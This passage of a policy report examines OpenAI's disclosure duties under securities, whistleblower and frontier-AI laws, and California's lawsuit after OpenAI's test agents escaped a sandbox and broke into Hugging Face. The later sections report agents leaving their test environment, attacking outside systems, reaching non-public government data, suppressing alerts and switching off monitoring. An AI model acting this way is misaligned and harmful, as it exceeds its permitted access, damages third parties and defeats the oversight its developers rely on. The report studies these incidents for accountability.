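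The SEC could reduce some of these requirements before OpenAI lists. According to Aguilar and Bracy, it has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations when they go public.

### Who could act on a false statement

Investors cannot sue over the confidential draft, because nobody has bought shares based on it. OpenAI must still be truthful in the draft, because knowingly lying to the SEC is a federal crime.

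Once the registration takes effect, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives investors their strongest claim. People who can trace their shares to the offering can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the registration statement and the banks that sold the shares. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, but the company has very few defences. Section 11 also applies when a company omits a material fact that the rules require, so OpenAI could be liable if it left out Helion altogether.

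Investors who bought or sold later would usually rely on Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, which also covers private sales of shares. They must show that OpenAI knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate part of that rule.

The SEC can act before investors lose money. It can halt an offering and ask a court to fine executives or bar them from running listed companies, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for deliberate fraud. In 2023 the ride-hailing company Lyft paid $10 million to settle SEC charges that it had failed to disclose a director's interest in a pre-listing sale of about $424 million of its shares. By comparison, the OpenAI charity could have owed at most about $2,200 for a false statement on its 2022 tax return.

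If OpenAI left a deal like Helion out of its disclosures, it could argue that the deal was immaterial, since $500 million is 0.04% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion. The SEC's staff reject a purely numerical test, though, and a chief executive's possible gain of $9 billion from his own company's purchase would matter to many investors whatever its size relative to OpenAI. But damages under section 11 depend on how far the shares have fallen, and the company can reduce them by showing that something else caused the fall. If the share price barely moved on the news, investors would recover little or nothing. Someone whose only complaint was that the deal had harmed the Foundation's mission would have no claim under these laws, and would have to persuade Bonta or Jennings to act.

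## Frontier AI laws and protection for employees who report

OpenAI's employees often learn of governance problems long before investors or attorneys general do. For instance, the staff who avoided the Slack channel about Helion knew of the proposed investment before the public did. Until May 2024, a departing employee who criticised OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars.

### The exit agreements

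OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 without signing, expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. The news site Vox revealed these terms on 17 May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, announced they were leaving.

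Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published documents that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company that held employees' equity. They included the power to cancel shares. He may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers draft. Even without cancelling shares, OpenAI could penalise former employees who criticised it by excluding them from its occasional share sales, then the only practical way to turn their equity into cash.

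On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from the standard papers and released people from earlier promises not to disparage the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

A company can protect its technical secrets with an ordinary confidentiality clause. A non-disparagement clause also stops criticism that reveals no secret, such as the opinion that managers mislead the board. Because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. These restrictions may help explain why the fullest public account of the 2023 crisis to appear that month came from Helen Toner, a former unpaid director. A year later, former employees signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. Under the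 old terms, signing it could have cost them their shares.

A private contract does not override a legal order to testify, so an attorney general can subpoena a former employee despite such a clause, but only if the attorney general knows whom to ask.

### What employees asked for

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter entitled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

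- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money an employee has earned;
- to let current and former employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture in which employees can criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

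The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. Many governance failures are legal too. For example, a chief executive who keeps directors badly informed may not be breaking any law that an employee could identify. OpenAI replied to the signatories that its staff could already use an anonymous hotline.

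In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a letter that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up the rewards the SEC pays for tips and to ask the company's permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to inspect all such agreements, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make it tell employees about their rights. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

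The SEC does not appear to have announced any action. It could have acted even though OpenAI was private, as it did in 2023 when it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower rewards. But the rule the SEC enforced against Monolith protects only people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. An employee who thought OpenAI's directors were neglecting the charity's mission would have needed protection from a different law.

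### What SB 53 makes public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI expected more than seven times that amount in 2024.

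SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the statute. Only one mentions governance: "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the other processes. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what companies must disclose. OpenAI could meet the governance requirement by naming an internal safety group, without explaining who appoints OpenAI's directors or how they handle conflicts of interest.

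The framework still matters for governance because a large developer must comply with whatever it has written there. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the Safety and Security Committee a role in overseeing how managers apply it. If OpenAI materially changed that role in the framework, SB 53 would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under the California agreement, by contrast, only the attorney general must be told of a change to the committee's authority. But SB 53 would not require OpenAI to publish anything if it changed the committee's powers in a board resolution that the framework doesn't mention.

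A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to name the people who approved the release or record whether any director objected.

Companies may redact these documents only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI was not subject to such rules when it summarised the WilmerHale review.

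### What only the state receives

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the office about. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through a portal that the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to.

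The public cannot obtain any of these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with combined, anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few large frontier developers, an informed reader might guess which one had caused an incident, but not what its directors knew.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require either death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, partly because the law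 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. KQED may still be right that the law didn't require a report, since it isn't clear that the agents deceived OpenAI or that the attack met the standard for catastrophic risk.

KQED notes that California requires a hacked company to disclose the loss of personal data, but that companies have no similar duty to tell the public when one of their own AI models escapes their controls.

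### Who can report in California

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain dangers or violations, and from making contracts that prevent them from reporting. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

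The framework's contents can therefore determine whether a governance complaint qualifies. Suppose a safety engineer learns that managers hid a failed test from the Safety and Security Committee. If the published framework promises that the committee will see such results, the company has violated the framework and therefore SB 53, and the engineer can report it. Otherwise, the engineer has to show a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 would not protect an accountant who discovered that Altman had an undisclosed interest in a supplier, because accounting is not a safety job and the problem is not catastrophic. California's general whistleblower law would protect the accountant only if the accountant had reasonable cause to think that the arrangement broke some law.

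An employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. SB 53 does not protect people who go to a journalist or publish what they know, although *A Right to Warn* called for such protection where other channels fail. It also does not clearly protect people who have already left, since it refers to employees. It would probably prevent OpenAI from giving a safety employee an exit agreement that banned protected reports, because that person would still work there when signing.

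Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell each person who makes a report, every month, what the company has done about it. At least quarterly, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. At OpenAI those directors would be OpenAI Group's, because the Foundation does not develop models. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so they would see the reports. Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board and have no right under SB 53 to see the reports, even though they sit on the committee that supervises safety. OpenAI could choose to share the reports with them.

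Employees can enforce these protections themselves. Once an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues and make the company pay the employee's lawyers if it loses. These rights may soon matter in practice, since California's November 2026 lawsuit alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising concerns.

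Enforcement of the rest of SB 53 depends on the attorney general, who alone can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The revenue OpenAI expected for 2024 amounts to more than $1 million every two and a half hours.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires almost the same framework and release reports, including the item on internal governance. New York's wording could help outsiders more, because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

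Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that only Illinois requires independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
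| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Disclosure of owners | No | To the state | Apparently not |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois's audits could reveal more about governance than anything California requires. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether it complies with the framework requirements, including those on internal governance. According to the software vendor Carahsoft, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, so an auditor of OpenAI could not report only orally, as WilmerHale seems to have done. But the auditor would compare the company's practices with the company's own framework, so a vague framework would be easy to satisfy.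 The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says these requirements make Illinois's whistleblower rules stronger than California's. California's protection is stronger in one respect. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the Illinois law expressly creates no private right to sue. New York's law also creates no private right to sue, and it has no whistleblower provisions.

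New York is the only one of the three that clearly requires information about ownership. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's registration portal opened in November 2026 and that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a private company to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, can owe $1,000 a day.

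OpenAI's list should therefore include both the Foundation and Microsoft. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger when the recapitalization closed, so an official who saw only the list might conclude that Microsoft had more influence than the Foundation. The statute covers ownership but does not mention the right to appoint directors, so OpenAI may not have to disclose the special share that lets the Foundation choose the whole board. The state office in charge, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, could add a question about control, because the statute lets it decide what else the filing must contain.

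A stock listing would reduce this disclosure. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more, so with these holdings OpenAI would list no owners. Securities filings would give investors far better information, but New York's list would no longer mention the charity. The list would also be unlikely to show the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust's shares carry no economic rights.

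It is also unclear whether the public will see these filings. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A list of company names alone would hardly need that exception, so the legislature may have expected the office to publish more. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from New York's public records law but does not mention ownership filings, so a journalist could at least request one.

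Under the text published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. It could use this broader power to make companies publish details of their governance, such as which board committee reviewed a dangerous model. A company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act's concern with catastrophic risk.

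### Why the charity owes nothing extra

Whether each of the three laws applies depends on a developer's size and the computing power it uses. None of them places additional duties on a charity that controls a developer. In California and New York, the OpenAI Foundation counts as an "affiliate" because it controls OpenAI, but the only effect is that the foundation's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, which OpenAI would pass without it. Anthropic, which no charity controls, must publish the same kinds of documents as OpenAI.

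There are good reasons to treat AI companies alike whether or not a non-profit controls them. A dangerous model can do as much damage whoever owns its developer, and extra duties for charities might discourage founders from giving a charity control. But the laws rely on each company's governance to put its safety framework into practice, and the Foundation is part of OpenAI's governance. If the Foundation's directors stopped supervising the company, none of these laws would require them to tell the public. Their duties to explain their conduct come from charity law and the 2025 agreements.

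### What the European Union makes public

The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each model. The European Commission must also publish a list of the models it considers capable of causing systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must send regulators fuller documentation and reports of serious incidents, which regulators generally keep confidential. OpenAI has signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which asks companies to set out who is responsible for managing systemic risk, up to board level. But the code requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic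 risk, so the public may never see how OpenAI divides those responsibilities.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against behaviour like deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

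OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. It said neither its tests nor its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had found such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

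OpenAI's defence works better against a possible charge of making a false statement about compliance than against one of failing to comply with its framework. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to comply, so on the second charge a judge would have to decide what the framework required. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

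Johnston's group could make the accusation because the framework and the release report were both public, so outsiders could compare them. They cannot make a similar comparison with OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy. However, OpenAI did not have to publish the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning or disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee had considered the question.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Rob Bonta does not appear to have announced a case over the model since. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law, in the events that led to that attack (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, but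 it cannot apply the Act to anything a company did before 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Midas Project cannot itself ask a court for SB 53's penalties, and Bonta's office could decline to pursue the organization's complaint without explaining why.

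## California's subpoena and lawsuit after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the incident, alleging among other things that OpenAI had told his investigators very little. He has announced no case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

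### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to the Associated Press. The company said it had learned that its agents were out of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In August, its spokesperson Nate Evans said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and promised that it would send a technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement.

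Three outside researchers published their own report at the same time. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for another safety organisation. OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

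Even with these limits, OpenAI was more open about this failure than about the 2023 board crisis, when it published only a summary of a law firm's findings. It also had less choice, because Hugging Face had evidence of the attack on its own systems and could publish it whatever OpenAI did. By contrast, OpenAI, its directors and its lawyers held almost all the evidence about Altman's dismissal.

More incidents became public in September and the following weeks. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI and outside researchers found other cases in which agents used websites or communicated online in ways OpenAI did not intend. In one, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts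 and switch off monitoring.

OpenAI has since created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, and has begun to disclose such incidents voluntarily. This probably gives the public more information than SB 53 does, since incident reports under that law go only to the state. But OpenAI decides what to include and when to publish it.

### The investigations

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Around 1 October he served an investigative subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks. His office also invited anyone with information to come forward, which could include OpenAI's own staff.

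Other states had acted earlier. Several attorneys general objected in a letter of 4 August, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was really isolated. The same month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) used the state's law on deceptive trade practices to subpoena the company that runs OpenAI's business. The subpoena defined "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation. Alabama has no special authority over the foundation, a Delaware charity based in California, but it could use consumer law to ask for the foundation's documents.

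Alabama's lawyers also wanted the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. With that list, they could go straight to the best witnesses. But OpenAI would have to compile it, and it could expose employees who had complained in confidence. The lawyers defined the incident using OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, so that OpenAI could not narrow the questions by editing the page.

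Two wider inquiries overlap with California's subpoena and lawsuit. In June 2026, before the attack, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to ChatGPT's users. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer regulator, sent its own demands in October. Material that companies are compelled to give the commission is exempt from public records requests under federal law, so its inquiry may not produce any public information about OpenAI's governance for a long time.

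### How a company can resist a subpoena

California's Government Code lets Bonta subpoena businesses, whether or not a charity controls them. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's Supreme Court set a lenient test for investigative subpoenas. The agency must have authority to investigate the subject, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

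A company that objects to the subpoena can answer some questions, refuse others and wait for the state to act, without going to court itself. It may argue that a demand is too broad, or that the documents are privileged or contain trade secrets. More often, the two sides' lawyers negotiate narrower questions, and the company delivers documents in batches over several months. The subpoena carries no automatic fine for delay.

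To enforce a subpoena, the attorney general petitions a superior court. A judge orders the company to explain its refusal and, if the subpoena is valid, orders it to comply. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys the judge's order. Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, used this procedure against Facebook in November 2019. He complained that the company had refused to search the emails of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. The petition also revealed an investigation that his office had not previously confirmed.

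Legal privilege may protect less of an incident review than a company expects. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. OpenAI could face the same argument if it withheld a technical analysis on the grounds that its lawyers had requested the analysis.

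Information a company provides under subpoena usually stays secret at first, because the Government Code makes it a crime for officials to reveal confidential business information obtained that way. Exceptions include presenting it in court. Bonta could therefore question OpenAI for years without the public learning its answers, which would most likely be revealed through a lawsuit.

He sued about six and a half weeks after serving the subpoena, apparently without first asking a judge to enforce it. The lawsuit gives him stronger ways to obtain evidence. If OpenAI defied repeated orders to produce evidence, a judge could eventually treat disputed facts as proven against the company.

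### The state's allegations

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

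The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its questions with only a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, according to a CyberScoop report quoted by The Vanguard USA. If that is accurate, the state received almost nothing about what managers or directors discussed among themselves. Still, six weeks is not long to answer a broad subpoena, and OpenAI may have planned to send more.

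OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The public learned the figure from the lawsuit. It is OpenAI's own count of what Bonta calls "incidents," and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless, but outsiders can't tell how many because, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions about them.

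The first of the two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can use this law without showing that a competitor or customer lost money. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about its testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The allegation about misleading people is more relevant to disclosure, because OpenAI could be liable for a deceptive description of its test procedures on a blog even though it did not have to publish one.

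The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Courts have sometimes applied the category very broadly. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million after California courts held them responsible for the nuisance of lead paint in old houses. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, so Bonta can't be sure of winning this claim.

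### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants an injunction, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty against each defendant for each violation. The injunction would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

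If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $1.25 trillion. But judges can also count each misleading communication as a violation. A California trial judge did so in a case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per communication, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022. OpenAI's statements about safe testing reached far more people than its agents' attacks did, so the claim about misleading the public could bring larger penalties.

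The injunction would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money. A judge who believes the company has already fixed the problem may see no need for an order, so OpenAI has a reason to prove its repairs in detail, which would require evidence the state could test.

### A case without charity law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on nuisance, but not California's charity statutes or the agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta in 2025. Press accounts describe only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. Bonta named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant but grouped the charity with OpenAI Group, the company it supervises, under the name "OpenAI", as though they were one business.

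He had practical reasons for this choice. To win under charity law, he would have to show that the Foundation's directors breached their duties, and a court would probably apply Delaware's standards, which are lenient toward directors who act in good faith. The law on unfair business practices applies to any company operating in California, wherever it is incorporated. A victory would also help him in cases against other AI developers, which are not controlled by charities.

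But the judge will probably not have to decide whether the Foundation's directors supervised OpenAI properly, and these claims provide no clear basis for removing them. The judge also will not need to interpret OpenAI's promise in the 2025 agreement to give Bonta timely information about its operations. If OpenAI stonewalled him, it may have broken that promise too, and a ruling on that promise could have shown how much it requires.

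The choice also means that if Bonta wins, the penalties would go to the state and county, unlike money recovered under charity law. This would be odd, because Bonta is responsible for protecting the Foundation's assets and would be taking some of them. The amounts may be small next to the Foundation's $140 billion, but a judge concerned about this could order OpenAI Group to pay instead.

Bonta could still ask the court's permission to add a charity claim, sue separately, or use the charity statutes to demand the Foundation's records.

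### OpenAI's defence

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Pusateri promised continued cooperation and objected that the state was treating a problem known to all the leading AI developers as OpenAI's alone. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since July that included the published reports, notices to the affected organisations and stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI would support practical safety standards for the whole industry. When the subpoena arrived, he had promised to provide information about the incident and OpenAI's response.

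OpenAI's complaint of unequal treatment has some truth to it. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have entered, and Bonta has sued neither. He did say in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But OpenAI's argument is a better case for industry-wide rules than a legal defence, since a company can't escape liability by showing that its rivals did the same thing.

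A stronger objection, which Pusateri did not make in that statement, is that the lawsuit could discourage disclosure. The state built parts of its case on what OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and if every published incident becomes an allegation, other companies' lawyers will advise them to publish less. A judge setting penalties can consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and prompt disclosure would be good evidence that it was not deliberate. But disclosure should not bring immunity, because a company could then excuse any danger by announcing it.

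The allegations have not gone to trial, and no court has ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. OpenAI does not appear to have responded in court yet. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it or ask the judge to reject it.

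### Reasons for secrecy during repairs

A company has a better reason to stay silent about a security failure it is still repairing than about why it dismissed its chief executive, because others can exploit an open flaw once it is described. Security researchers usually handle this problem by setting a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A 90-day period starting with OpenAI's July announcement would have ended on 19 October, four weeks before the lawsuit. Flaws OpenAI discovered later would have had later deadlines.

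The security argument is weaker against a regulator, which can receive the details in confidence. It still has some force, because regulators can also leak information by accident. In June 2022, Bonta's department exposed personal data about roughly 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. OpenAI could reasonably ask investigators to read the most sensitive technical documents on its premises instead of taking copies. It had less apparent reason to redact messages it had already sent to outsiders, unless the recipients had asked for confidentiality.

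Trade secrets are another legitimate concern, since a full description of OpenAI's training systems would help its competitors. California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it only if doing so would not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Most governance information isn't a trade secret. A competitor would gain nothing from learning, for example, how many times agents escaped or which executive heard about it first.

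OpenAI promised in August to publish once its review was complete. The reason for waiting is different here, because early accounts are often wrong. On 4 August the state attorneys general were still writing about a single escaped agent, and later accounts put the number at about 700. But a company can publish what it knows and correct it later. Federal rules already require this of listed companies, which must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and amend the filing when they learn more. Those rules cover incidents on a company's own systems. They might have applied to OpenAI if it had been listed in July, because California alleges that the agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

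### The terms for outside assessors

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work as "embedded assessors" with access to some of its internal models and records. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed in September.

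| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses the staff it may interview and can request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the two sides have not agreed the scope of a second assessment |
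| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi quotes. It will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. WilmerHale's review of the 2023 crisis gave the public no comparable protection, because OpenAI wrote the announcement and outsiders could not tell what it had left out.

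The rules on interviews are stricter. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning about an escaped agent. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the engineer, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If OpenAI has approved the engineer, Apollo can publish the account only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but readers would not learn that the missing information was about a warning.

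OpenAI has a fair reason to want some control, because an employee may be mistaken or not know all the facts, but a right of reply would address that and still let Apollo publish. The present rule lets OpenAI block the claims that are hardest to prove from documents, including many about failures of oversight. SB 53 doesn't clearly help the engineer, because it doesn't cover disclosures to an outside assessor.

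According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the attack, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. The engineer would also know about these dismissals. Even if they were justified, they would make other employees more careful about talking to an assessor.

### Whether the terms meet Altman's pledge

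In September, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. All three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

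Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be especially useful for checking the company's account of the Hugging Face attack, since they should show who noticed the warning signs and what they did about them. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with the Hugging Face attack as its example, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

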